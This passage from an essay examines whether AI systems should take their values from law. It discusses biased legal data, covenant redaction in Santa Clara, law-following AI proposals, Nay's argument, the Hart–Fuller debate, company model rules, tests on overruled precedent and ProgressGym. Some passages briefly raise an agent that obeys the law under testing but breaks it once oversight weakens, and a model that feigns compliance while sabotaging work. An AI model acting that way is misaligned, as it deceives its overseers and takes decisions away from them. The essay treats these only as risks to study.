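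The developer could go further and swap the words "landlord" and "tenant". The new copies would describe tenants evicting their landlords, which no court has the power to order. Removing a landlord–tenant direction from an embedding would do similar damage, because it would put "evict" equally close to both words. A tenant who relied on the resulting model could miss a deadline. The state may also have defensible reasons for its rule, such as encouraging owners to rent out spare rooms, and a developer editing training data is in a poor position to decide whether those reasons are good enough.

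Debiasing can help tenants by correcting what a model leaves out about their rights. Many American states forbid landlords to evict a tenant in retaliation for reporting unsafe conditions. If tenants without lawyers seldom raise that defence, few opinions will discuss it, and a model trained on those opinions may fail to mention it. A developer could correct this error about the law by adding statutes and tenants' guides to the training data. Once the model describes both sides' rights accurately, the landlord's remaining advantage comes from the law itself, which only a legislature or a court can change.

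### Finding racial covenants in Santa Clara County

Language models can help change the law by finding the texts that need to change. The clearest example involves the racial covenants that property developers once copied into house deeds. The US Supreme Court made them unenforceable in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 made them illegal, but the words stayed in the deeds. California used to let homeowners apply to have a covenant modified, but Santa Clara County received only a handful of requests. In 2021 the state therefore ordered all 58 counties to find and redact the covenants themselves.

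Santa Clara County has 24 million property records, which would take one person about 160 years to read. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Stanford-led team worked with the county on 5.2 million pages of older records. The team converted the scans to text and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on deeds that people had labelled. The model flagged likely covenants and highlighted the wording, and county lawyers decided what to redact.

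On 739 test pages, the model found 99.4% of the pages with covenants and raised no false alarms. A keyword search found 97.1%, but it wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without covenants, partly because "white" is also a surname and a colour. Running the model over the whole collection took six days and cost $258 in computing, not counting the work of labelling deeds or the lawyers' time. Surani and colleagues estimate that going through the collection would have taken one employee almost ten years and cost $1.4 million.

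The test was easier than the real task because about 70% of the test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 0.2% of the deeds in the collection. Only about 220 test pages had no covenant and could produce a false alarm. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 52,000 false alarms across 5.2 million pages. The team therefore also checked a random sample of 200 of the model's final results and found two mistakes, which is much better evidence that its findings are reliable. It is harder to know how many covenants the model missed, because the researchers had selected most of the labelled pages by searching for racial terms. Such a search can miss covenants that don't mention race, like the one against buyers "injurious to the locality" that Michigan's highest court read in 1927 as excluding Black people.

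Some of the early false alarms were fair housing clauses from the 1970s, which banned racial discrimination. The training data contained no such clauses, and the model classified them as racial covenants, much as the toxicity filters had misclassified *Loving*. The team removed most of these errors by discarding low-confidence results and any clause that contained the words "fair housing".

The search found about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants, and lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 of them by the time of the paper. Some covered whole neighbourhoods, including one that applied to 196 homes in Palo Alto. Surani and colleagues estimate that covenants applied to one in four properties in the county in 1950. Ten developers appear to be responsible for about a third of the covenants, which is strong evidence that a few drafters can spread a clause widely.

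Some critics object that redaction erases history. The legal historian Carol Rose compared it to Stalin deleting a rival from the record. California's law largely avoids this by requiring counties to keep the original wording, and the project made the history easier to study by mapping where the covenants were. Another objection is that governments would do more good by spending the money on housing, since nobody can enforce the covenants. The low cost of the search weakens this objection, but the redactions gave nobody a new legal right.

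The courts and Congress had already made the covenants unenforceable, so the county only needed to find them. A similar model could probably find every lease in a large collection that lets the landlord end the tenancy without a reason, but lawyers would have no legal grounds to redact those clauses as long as the state permits them.

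## The case for taking AI values from law

A developer can stop a model from favouring Yeager over Orozco and still not know how it should treat landlords and tenants. Deciding that requires a standard of right and wrong, and several researchers want to take it from the law. Some want AI systems to learn society's values from law, while others only want them to refuse to break it. Power imbalances in legal texts are a much bigger problem for the first proposal than for the second.

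### Nay's argument

The more ambitious proposal comes from Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*. John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't specify in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation, so an AI system needs a source of social values to learn from.
2. In a democracy, law is the most legitimate summary of those values that anyone has.
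3. Law is detailed and up to date, and courts settle disputes about what it requires.
4. AI systems should therefore learn society's values from law.

Law would then be the system's value signal, the evidence from which it learns how it ought to act.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Developers can rate only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of situation and action during training, and the system has to extrapolate to the rest. Changing the locks when a tenant is three weeks behind on the rent is one such combination. Nay thinks legal standards can help because lawyers developed them for much the same problem. A trustee must act loyally towards the beneficiary, for example, and courts have applied that duty to many situations that nobody had foreseen.

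Nay concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and so combines citizens' preferences imperfectly. He still prefers it to surveys, to workers who label situations as ethical or unethical, and to the developers' own beliefs, because none of these has an authoritative way to combine what different people want. His claim also depends on somebody parsing the law properly, which is hard because readers can seldom tell from a statute's text whether a rule expresses a widely shared value or an advantage that one side won long ago.

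### Obeying the law without learning values from it

Kolt and colleagues make the more modest claim that legal alignment is a lower bound, meaning that a safe and ethical AI system has to respect the law but also needs other sources of values. Designers would still have to choose which country's laws the system follows, which areas of law count, and how it interprets them.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It argues that agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify this before giving agents any official power. An official who wanted to jail a critic without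 charge would then have to find human helpers. Here the law restrains the stronger side, as E. P. Thompson thought it could.

O'Keefe doesn't want AI to follow every law, which he called hard and unnecessary in the online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal. A reader objected that an AI following human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so a separate commitment to law would add little. That would be a good objection if developers could reliably give AI systems good preferences, but the commitment is mainly useful when they fail to do so.

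Taking AI values from law could also fail. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, but doubts that developers can make compliance last. An agent might obey the law during testing and break it once oversight weakens. Other ways of giving AI systems values face the same problem.

The difference between obeying law and learning values from it matters most where no rule applies. For example, one rule lets a landlord end a monthly tenancy with 30 days' notice and no reason. An agent that only obeys this rule will protect the tenant by refusing to serve a ten-day notice. But if an agent treats the rule as evidence of what society values, it might conclude that an owner's flexibility matters more than a tenant's security. It could then apply that conclusion when a charity asks for help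 deciding how long families may stay in its emergency housing, even though no legislature has voted on that question.

### People who had no vote

Nay's second premise works only if the people who live under a law have some say in it. Many people disadvantaged by older laws had none, and some people still have none. Puerto Rico's roughly three million residents, most of them US citizens, live under federal statutes but have no voting member of Congress. Noncitizens in most countries can't vote for the legislators who write immigration law.

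Old law can also resurface. In April 2024, Arizona's highest court ruled that prosecutors could enforce an 1864 statute banning nearly all abortions, which a legislature had passed 48 years before Arizona women could vote. The legislature voted to repeal it within weeks, before prosecutors could start enforcing it, and that November about 62% of voters approved a constitutional right to abortion. The 1864 statute was poor evidence of what Arizonans valued in 2024. Voters could correct this quickly because the ruling was widely known, but they are less likely to correct rules that few of them have heard of, such as those on which creditors get paid first.

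The premise doesn't support taking AI values from the law of countries without free elections. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim about legitimacy to democracies under the rule of law. A developer whose product is available in a dictatorship therefore needs a standard from outside the local law for deciding which local laws deserve respect.

Even a fully democratic law may be weak evidence of values. Legislators might back a farm subsidy in return for votes on a new road, even if most of the public wants neither. People would still have good reason to obey the result, because a legitimate process produced it. But Nay's argument depends on the law also reflecting values, and an AI system that learned from the subsidy would treat a bargain between legislators as a moral opinion. This objection is weaker against Kolt and colleagues' version, because a system can comply with a rule without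 adopting it as a value.

### Where the law is silent

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law covers only a small part of a community's values, which is why they call it a lower bound. In most American states, for example, a strong swimmer with no connection to a drowning child may legally walk past, and the law rarely covers lying to a friend. An AI system that learned its values from law alone could wrongly conclude that conduct is acceptable because no law prohibits it.

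Nay can correctly reply that broad standards, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, cover many situations that specific rules miss. But a trustee owes that duty to their own beneficiaries. A very loyal AI agent that manages flats for a landlord would use every legal advantage against the tenants.

Automation can increase a lawful advantage. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers generally expect people to enforce rules only some of the time. If a lease allows a $75 fee for each late payment, a human landlord may overlook a delay of one day, but an AI agent that manages 500 flats can charge the fee every time. Tenants are then worse off even though the law and the lease haven't changed.

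Calling law a lower bound also assumes that it never forbids the right action. Let *M* be the set of actions that morality allows and *L* the set that the law allows. Obeying the law can't stop anyone from acting morally if

*M* ⊆ *L*

which means that every moral action is also a legal one. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 broke this condition by threatening anyone who hid a fugitive with a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. Hiding the fugitive was in *M* but not in *L*. A system that treated the Act as a minimum standard would have refused to help. An unjust permission, such as the one that let business owners turn away Black customers, causes less trouble for the lower-bound view, because a system can obey the law and still decline to take part.

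### Courts as an answer key

Nay's third premise appeals to engineers because training works best when someone can check the answers. He writes that law offers "verifiable resolutions", ultimately from court opinions and otherwise from legal experts. A survey offers no comparable way to decide which of two respondents is right.

But courts decide only the cases that reach them. In the earlier insurance example, the insurer settled every claim whose facts favoured the claimant, so a developer who used the court decisions as an answer key would have verified answers only for cases where the claimant's facts were weak. Experts could fill some of the gap, provided the developer hired lawyers who represent claimants as well as lawyers who represent insurers.

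A court's answer also verifies only what the law is. In 1857, the US Supreme Court ruled that Dred Scott could not be a citizen. A model that predicted this ruling would have been right about American law, but it would have learned something terrible about who counts as a member of society.

### Company rules, raters and surveys

Defenders of law can answer most of this well by arguing that an AI system has to get its values from somewhere and that the alternatives have their own power imbalances.

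| Source of values | Who decides what goes in | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators, agencies and judges | People without a vote or money for lawyers |
| Company rules | The company's staff | Nearly everyone else |
| Paid raters | Workers following the company's instructions | People the company doesn't hire |
| Surveys | Whoever writes the questions, then the respondents | People who don't respond |

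OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, using the judgments of about 40 contractors. They worked from OpenAI's instructions, and contractors who object to a company's instructions usually have little power to change them.

OpenAI has invited the public to object to the balance it struck in its latest rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). But a company can ignore the replies. An analysis in Lawfare, a US legal publication, leaves open whether outside examiners of Anthropic's constitution for Claude will have meaningful authority to amend it. A tenants' union that dislikes the 30-day rule can at least lobby against it, and its members can vote. If they win, the landlords have to comply.

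I find no similar advantage for law over surveys on inclusion.

A survey can give noncitizens and people in other countries the same weight as everyone else, which no national legislature does. Its weakness is that respondents, unlike lawmakers, don't have to settle on one rule or find the money for it.

The comparison supports giving law a large role, but it doesn't show that law is the best source on every subject. In 1955, a company rule against racial discrimination would have been a far better guide than Mississippi's statutes. The difference between law and company rules may also shrink. Kolt and colleagues warn of a circular process in which AI systems help write the laws that are supposed to govern them, which they compare to an industry capturing its regulator.

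### Evil laws and unequal laws

Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system will clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They leave open whether it will comply with laws that are not openly immoral but reflect or amplify existing inequality. Their examples are a tax law that harms most of the population but has not been challenged in court, and one that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it.

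The minority in the second example can't readily undo the rule by ordinary means, so the rule meets at least one of the conditions for an entrenched advantage. The American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should generally defer to legislatures but look much harder at laws that burden minorities whom the majority has shut out of politics. An AI system could likewise treat such a burden as a reason for extra care, but not as permission to disobey.

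The form this care takes depends on the system's job. An AI tax adviser that refused to apply the law would expose its client to penalties, and the client might well belong to the minority that the law harms. It would do better to calculate the tax correctly, look for every lawful relief and explain how to challenge the rule. An agent that chooses whom the tax authority audits has more power over the minority, so its designers have more reason to check whom it selects.

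Existing law also offers the weaker side some help when a rule is ambiguous. Courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour and unclear contracts against the drafter. US courts resolve many ambiguities in treaties with Native American tribes in the tribes' favour. An AI system that used these methods would sometimes help the weaker side while staying within the law, but these methods don't apply when a rule is clear.

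### Hart and Fuller on Nazi law

The best-known debate about whether an evil rule can be law concerns a German informer. In 1944, a woman reported her husband, a soldier on leave, for insulting Hitler at home. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. After the war, a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. She had argued in her defence that her husband had broken the law of the time.

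The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch had argued that judges should apply an unjust statute unless the injustice is intolerable, in which case the statute isn't valid law. His view is close to the two grades that Kolt and colleagues describe. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected Radbruch's view in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. He thought the Nazi statutes were law and that whether to obey them was a separate, moral question. If the new state wanted to punish the informer, Hart argued, it should pass a retroactive law and admit that it was doing so.

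Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied in the same issue that the Nazi system had largely stopped being law. It relied on secret decrees and retroactive statutes, and its courts ignored their own rules when it suited them. (Both men relied on a report that the postwar court had declared the Nazi statute void. The report turned out to be wrong, but their arguments don't depend on it.)

The debate matters to a developer who writes "obey the law" into a model's instructions. On Fuller's view, a model could refuse to apply an evil decree and still claim perfect obedience, because the decree was never law. The model would be presenting a moral judgment as a legal one, and the developer might not notice. Hart's approach is easier to audit, because the model would have to report both that the decree is valid law and that the model is refusing to apply it.

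Fuller's formal tests would also miss many evil laws. The Fugitive Slave Act was public, applied to future conduct and had clear main commands, so Fuller's reasons for dismissing Nazi decrees would not apply to it. A tax rule that burdens a weak minority would pass his tests just as easily.

### Judges who enforced slavery

Even if we separate law from morality, as Hart does, it is still hard to refuse to follow a law once it is clearly immoral. In *Justice Accused* (1975), the Yale law professor Robert Cover studied judges who personally opposed slavery but enforced it anyway. One was Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts. In 1836, Shaw freed an enslaved girl whose owner had voluntarily brought her into the state, but in 1851 he refused to release Thomas Sims, whom a Georgia slaveholder claimed under the Fugitive Slave Act.

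Cover found that such judges eased the conflict in similar ways. They exaggerated the harm their disobedience would do to the legal system, wrote as though the law left them no choice, and placed the responsibility on lawmakers. But they often had some choice. Wisconsin's highest court ruled in the 1850s that the Act was unconstitutional, although the US Supreme Court later reversed the ruling.

This is an awkward precedent for legal alignment. A model trained to defer to law could learn to produce the same excuses, since old opinions are full of them. But judges and other officials who follow their consciences don't always help the weak. Many Southern officials who defied *Brown* believed they were resisting an unjust decision.

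### Choosing laws or never resisting

Kolt and colleagues warn that an AI system that selects which laws to follow could make the law less certain, apply it unequally and eventually erode the rule of law. Scale makes these risks worse, because a judge who refuses to enforce a statute affects the cases in one courtroom, while a widely used model could refuse to follow it in millions of conversations. Since the developer shapes the model's judgment, letting the model choose its laws would in practice give a private company a great deal of influence over which laws are followed.

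An AI system that never resists the law poses a different danger. Unjust laws have often depended on people willing to carry them out, and some refused. After a crowd in Boston rescued Shadrach Minkins from federal custody in 1851, prosecutors tried several of the rescuers and failed to convict any. If obedient AI agents did the work of clerks, marshals and jurors, this kind of resistance would disappear. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat the possibility of resistance as a useful feature of law.

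A simple calculation shows why the two grades call for different answers. Let *p* be the probability that a model is right to think a law unjust. Refusing prevents a harm of size *B* if the model is right, and causes a harm of size *C* if it is wrong. Refusal has the better expected result when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a law supports slavery, *B* might be 99 times as large as *C*, so refusal is better whenever *p* is above 1%. For a mildly unfair tax rule, *C* might be three times as large as *B*, because refusal exposes the client to penalties. Refusal would then be better only if *p* is above 75%, and the model should seldom be that sure, because people disagree so much about fair taxation.

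But the formula is a poor rule for a model to apply case by case. If the stakes are high enough, even a slight suspicion justifies refusal, so anyone who could make a routine law look murderous could stop the model from working. A short, public list of wrongs that the model will never assist is harder to manipulate. For everything else, the model could follow the law and state its objections openly.

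It also matters how a judge or an AI system resists. A judge who can't apply a law in good conscience can resign, refuse openly, or secretly twist the facts. If an AI system declines a task, people can still argue with it or do the task themselves. But if it pretends to comply while sabotaging the work, it takes the decision away from them, and they may never find out whether its judgment was sound.

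### Human rights law as an override

A list of wrongs needs a source, and Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law when national law violates people's rights. This source works well for the worst laws, such as those that allow slavery. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids slavery, and so does the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that more than 170 states have joined.

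Human rights law has its own history of unequal power. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, while European empires still ruled most of Africa. Later human rights treaties partly answer this objection, because many former colonies chose to join them.

The declaration is less useful for laws that merely reflect inequality. It protects both the right to own property and the right to a standard of living that includes housing, so a landlord and a tenant could each cite it in an eviction dispute. A developer who used it as an override would still have to decide which right comes first.

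### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who follows relevant laws and standards but refuses to cross basic ethical lines. Claude should weigh respect for the rule of law, among many other considerations, when a request could cause harm. Businesses that build products on Claude can't direct it to discriminate illegally against their users or to break consumer protection law.

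Anthropic also addresses harms that the law permits. It wants conscience to be a backstop if the law allows something morally catastrophic or changes for the worse, and it wants Claude to support checks on concentrated power even where no law requires them. Claude may refuse openly, as a conscientious objector, but should not use deception or sabotage. This approach works well for slavery but gives less definite guidance on an ordinary eviction, where the outcome depends on how Claude weighs the tenant's interests against the landlord's.

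OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. The October 2025 version of its rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), required its models to operate within applicable law, consistently with a set of red lines that rule out helping with genocide, forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance. If a local law requires a model to leave something out of an answer, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

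OpenAI has since revised the rulebook. It organised the current version, from October 2026, around five values, which include faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm but not obedience to law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged. The description of the rules that nobody can override now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. According to Constantin, most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

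OpenAI gives its models less room to object to lawful harms. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. In one example from the 2025 version, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first raising ethical questions, even though smoking kills millions of people a year.

In another pair of examples from 2025, OpenAI says its model should refuse to write "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate, but may write "no parents". The US Fair Housing Act restricts both preferences in housing advertisements, though it is disputed how far it covers people looking for a roommate. OpenAI's staff chose to treat the two exclusions differently, and they did not need a legislature's approval to do so.

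## Using historical law without fixing its imbalances

Overruled court decisions stay in the legal record, whereas OpenAI can delete a rule it comes to regret. The text of *Plessy v. Ferguson* hasn't changed since 1896, so it doesn't mention that *Brown v. Board of Education* later overruled it. Before a model can learn anything useful about values from legal history, it needs information about which laws are no longer in force and when they were overturned or repealed.

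### Finding out which law is dead

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave the models the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked three questions:

1. Which case or cases did this opinion overrule?
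2. Did it overrule this particular earlier case? (The right answer was always yes.)
3. Did the earlier case overrule the later one? (The right answer was always no.)

The two strongest models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the overruled case, all 236 pairs | 73% | 71% |
| Overrulings since 1954 (154 pairs) | 75% | 82% |
| Overrulings from 1882 to 1953 (65 pairs) | 72% | 54% |
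| Overrulings before 1882 (17 pairs) | 65% | 35% |
| Confirm a real overruling | 42% | 75% |
| Reject an impossible one | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5's 35% is based on only 17 pairs (6 of 17), but its drop from 82% to 54% is based on many more. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that is mostly modern and to the archaic terms and citation habits of older opinions. Gemini's scores fell much less, so a drop this large isn't inevitable. Poor performance on older cases matters here because courts decided many of the leading cases on slavery, tribal land and married women before 1882.

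The scores also depend on how the researchers asked the question. Gemini named the overruled case 73% of the time, but when they asked it to confirm the same fact, it answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown" but denied 55 real overrulings. The last question is easy because a model can answer it from the dates alone.

The test was easier than some real uses because it gave the models the overruling opinion. A user who asks about an obscure old decision may supply only that decision. The test also can't cover *Dred Scott*, because constitutional amendments undid it and no later court needed to overrule it.

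More recent tests show similar weaknesses. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models paragraphs in which one court discusses another court's decision, then asked how the later court had treated it. The best model chose the right broad category 79% of the time, but it recognised only 21 of the 30 decisions that were no longer valid. Lawyers usually check whether a decision is still valid with commercial services whose editors flag weakened precedents. Those services also miss or mislabel many, so developers have no completely accurate set of labels to train on.

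Models sometimes apply an old version of a statute when the new one governs, and sometimes do the reverse. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found the first mistake in Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on two long-settled topics, but only 7 of 10 on a topic where Parliament had amended the law in 2018. The models' errors tended to repeat the reasoning from before the amendment. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found the opposite mistake. All nine models in its main test scored above 70% on cases governed by new law and below 25% on cases governed by old law. Models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families had the same weakness, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% on old-law cases at a low effort setting and 33% at the maximum.

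A fairly simple remedy for statutes is to have software work out when the facts happened and show the model only the versions in force at that time. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), this substantially improved models' answers to 312 date-dependent questions about German law. Web search helped less reliably and biased the models towards newer law.

Someone has to assemble those versions first, and models are not yet good at it. A study cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that models merged a single amendment into a statute exactly right 50% of the time and a chain of amendments 21% of the time.

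It is harder to tell whether a court decision is still current, because decisions have no version number. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Its developers had it search the defenders' own briefs and guidance instead of case law, partly because searching case law directly could return overturned decisions. The briefs and guidance include alerts about such decisions.

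Knowing that a case has been overruled also doesn't help if the model cites it anyway. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal work and other uses, includes a test of 401 scenarios in which a user tells the model to draft an argument that relies on an overruled case. The model should decline or explain the problem. None of these tests covers GPT-6 or later models, which may well do better.

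### Four designs

A developer who has labelled every legal text with its date and current status could use the old texts to inform a model's values in at least four ways.

In a **current-law design**, the model takes its values only from law now in force and treats the rest as history. Kolt and colleagues point out that law is useful as a target because legislatures and courts keep it up to date through their ordinary work. The developer doesn't have to decide what counts as an improvement. But an old rule stays in force until somebody removes it, so this design treats a rule that protects an entrenched advantage the same as a popular one.

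In a **trend design**, the model learns how the law has changed and projects the change forward. If legislatures have repeatedly extended the vote to more people, the model will lean towards extending it further.

A **principles design** looks for the ideas that best explain the law as a whole and discards rules that conflict with them. It follows the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called his theory "law as integrity" in *Law's Empire* (1986). Dworkin asked judges to interpret the law in two steps:

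1. **Fit:** find principles that could explain most of the community's past statutes and decisions.
2. **Justification:** if several sets of principles fit well enough, choose the one that makes the law morally best.

A decision that the chosen principles can't explain is then a mistake. Dworkin compared judges to novelists who each write one chapter of the same book. Each has to continue the story so far, but should also make it as good as possible.

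*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the well-known objection that telling judges to follow justice is empty unless people agree on what justice means. Requiring judges' principles to fit past law is also a problem, because if stronger parties wrote most of that law, the principles that fit it best may be those parties' own.

A **participation design** gives a law less weight if the people it burdens had no say in making it. It adapts Ely's theory of when judges should defer to legislatures. Ely built on a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), where the US Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against minorities might stop ordinary politics from protecting them.

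Ely thought that women could now protect themselves at the ballot box, so courts could usually trust new laws that treat the sexes differently. But he wanted courts to strike down such laws if they dated from before women could take part in politics, and let today's legislature decide whether to pass them again. Otherwise, women would have to use their new political influence to repeal those laws, a hurdle that men never faced.

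An AI system shouldn't strike laws down, but a developer could reduce their weight as evidence of values:

weight = share of the adults burdened by the rule who could vote for the body that made it

The formula gives the Fugitive Slave Act a weight of almost zero. It needs a different measure for judge-made law, such as who could become a judge or afford to sue. It also needs exceptions for laws like those against burglary. Burglars are always outvoted on these laws, but Ely answered that the laws plainly have a good purpose besides harming burglars. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe replied that theories like Ely's depend on moral judgments they claim to avoid. He was right, because somebody still has to decide which purposes are good enough.

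### Married women's property

The history of married women's property is a good test because the law changed completely, and almost everyone now agrees on which version was better. William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that "the husband and wife are one person in law", an English doctrine called coverture. A wife's money, goods and wages became her husband's. He controlled her land during the marriage, and she generally couldn't make contracts or sue on her own.

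Rich families could avoid much of this. Their lawyers put a daughter's property in a trust, which a separate set of courts would enforce against her husband. A woman who worked in a mill had no such protection for her wages, so coverture also increased inequality among women.

Legislatures dismantled the doctrine in stages. Mississippi passed an early American reform in 1839, mostly to protect wives' ownership of enslaved people. New York let wives keep their own property in 1848 and their wages in 1860. The British Parliament protected wives' wages and some inheritances in 1870, and all their property in 1882. Women could not vote for any of these legislatures.

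Suppose an Englishwoman marries with £300 in cash and no trust, and each design has to learn from the law of the time. Who should own the money under each design?

| Design | 1855 | 1871 | 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Husband | Husband | Wife |
| Trend | Husband | Probably the wife | Wife |
| Principles | Depends on the principle | Probably the wife | Wife |
| Participation | No answer | Probably the wife | Wife |

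The current-law design is wrong by today's standards until the 1882 Act takes effect, because the 1870 Act protected a wife's wages but not the cash she brought to the marriage.

The trend design does better in 1871. Parliament had just started to protect wives' property, so the model would predict more protection, eleven years before the next reform. The design doesn't help in 1855, because Parliament hadn't yet started. A model that also had the American statutes might have predicted the change, but the developer would first have had to decide that New York's law showed how England's would develop.

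In 1855, the unity of husband and wife explained nearly all of the law on marriage, while the principle that adults own what they earn or receive explained the rights of men, single women and wives with trusts. Dworkin's second step would have required a choice between these principles, and many English judges of the time sincerely believed that marital unity was the better ideal. A principles design would have helped wives only if its builder already favoured their cause.

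By 1871 the principles design has a stronger argument. A woman now owned the wages she earned the week after her wedding but not those she had saved the week before. Dworkin particularly disliked laws that apply a principle to some people and arbitrarily deny it to others. The easiest way to make the law coherent was to give married women full ownership of their property, although a determined defender of coverture could have called for repeal instead.

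The participation design gives coverture almost no weight in 1855, but lowering a weight doesn't add evidence to replace what it removes. The same problem arose with unpublished cases. A developer could look for evidence outside the law, such as the 1856 petitions to Parliament for wives' property rights, which gathered about 26,000 signatures. For 1871, the 1870 Act supplies the missing evidence. It gets a fair amount of weight because many of the husbands it burdened could vote. If the formula counted everyone affected by a law instead of only those it burdens, the Act would lose weight because the wives it helped had no vote, even though they needed no protection from a law that limited their husbands' power.

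All four designs give the right answer in 1883, when it is least useful, but they differ again on a more recent dispute. In *Borelli v. Brusseau* (1993), a Californian who had suffered a stroke promised to leave his wife certain property if she nursed him at home. She did, but he left the property to his daughter. The appeal court refused to enforce the promise. It held that a wife already owes her husband care, so she had given nothing in exchange.

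A current-law model would favor the daughter. A trend model would probably favor the wife, since legislatures and courts have spent more than 150 years turning spouses into separate legal persons. A principles model would have to choose between that idea and the idea that spouses should care for each other without payment. The rule grew out of coverture, but it now applies to husbands as well, and women in California have been able to vote since 1911. The participation design would give the rule considerable weight if it counts the legislature's failure to change it as approval, and very little otherwise.

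### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on trends, in *ProgressGym*. They want to prevent value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of present or past values, including mistaken ones, through AI systems. They worry that AI systems trained on today's opinions influence their users, whose opinions are then used to train the next systems. An AI system built this way in 1700 might have helped to preserve slavery.

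Qiu and colleagues collected 38 GB of text dating from 1221 to 2022. About 1.75 million of its 1.83 million documents come from the Pile of Law. Legal documents are shorter than books, but multiplying the number of documents by their average length still gives law about 69% of the text. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Clean the text with a small language model, which also translated old English into modern English.
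2. Train two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 further on each century's text. This gave 18 models to stand in for people of the 13th to 21st centuries.
3. Ask each model thousands of moral questions and summarise its answers as 19 numbers, covering matters such as loyalty, fairness and deception.
4. Compare the numbers using cosine similarity.

ProgressGym sets three tasks for AI systems that move through history one century at a time. In **PG-Follow**, the system must match each century's values. **PG-Predict** gives extra credit for matching the values of later centuries. In **PG-Coevolve**, simulated people also learn from the system's answers, and the score depends on whether these people's values end up close to those of later centuries.

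Qiu and colleagues compared lifelong methods, which retrain the system on each century's preferences as they are, with extrapolative methods, which predict future preferences and train the system on those. Suppose −1 means a century's model prefers to give property to the husband, and +1 means it prefers to give it to the wife. If the last two centuries were −1 and +1, an extrapolative method that extends the straight line predicts +3 for the next one and puts three copies of the answer favoring the wife in the training data.

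| Task | Highest possible score | Best lifelong method | Best extrapolative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse than the other approach on prediction, the task it was meant for, and slightly better on coevolution. Some versions failed badly. One scored 0.58 out of 8 on PG-Follow, probably because repeated training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the small differences on prediction and coevolution don't show that either approach is better.

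The more elaborate extrapolation can also give the wrong result for a reform that lasts. It uses the formula that Qiu and colleagues derive to fit a curve through the answers from three centuries and project it two centuries ahead. If the answers were −1, +1 and +1, the curve falls to −5. The system would learn that husbands are about to get their wives' property back, even though the reform had survived for a century.

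The stand-ins for historical people are also unconvincing. Llama 3 had already learned from an enormous amount of modern text. The 13th-century model's answer to a question about God and the king described what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. On some moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers, so even a system that never changed could score well. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models are limited in how well they reflect historical values.

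The mix of sources is another problem. The Pile of Law is mostly modern and American, so the early centuries must come mainly from books and pamphlets. Some of the apparent change in values could be a change in sources, from sermons to court filings. ProgressGym is a useful way to set up the problem, but it doesn't show that a model can learn moral progress from legal history.

### When the law gets worse

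Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because they don't specify which values are better. But PG-Predict rewards closeness to later centuries, so it assumes that later values are better.

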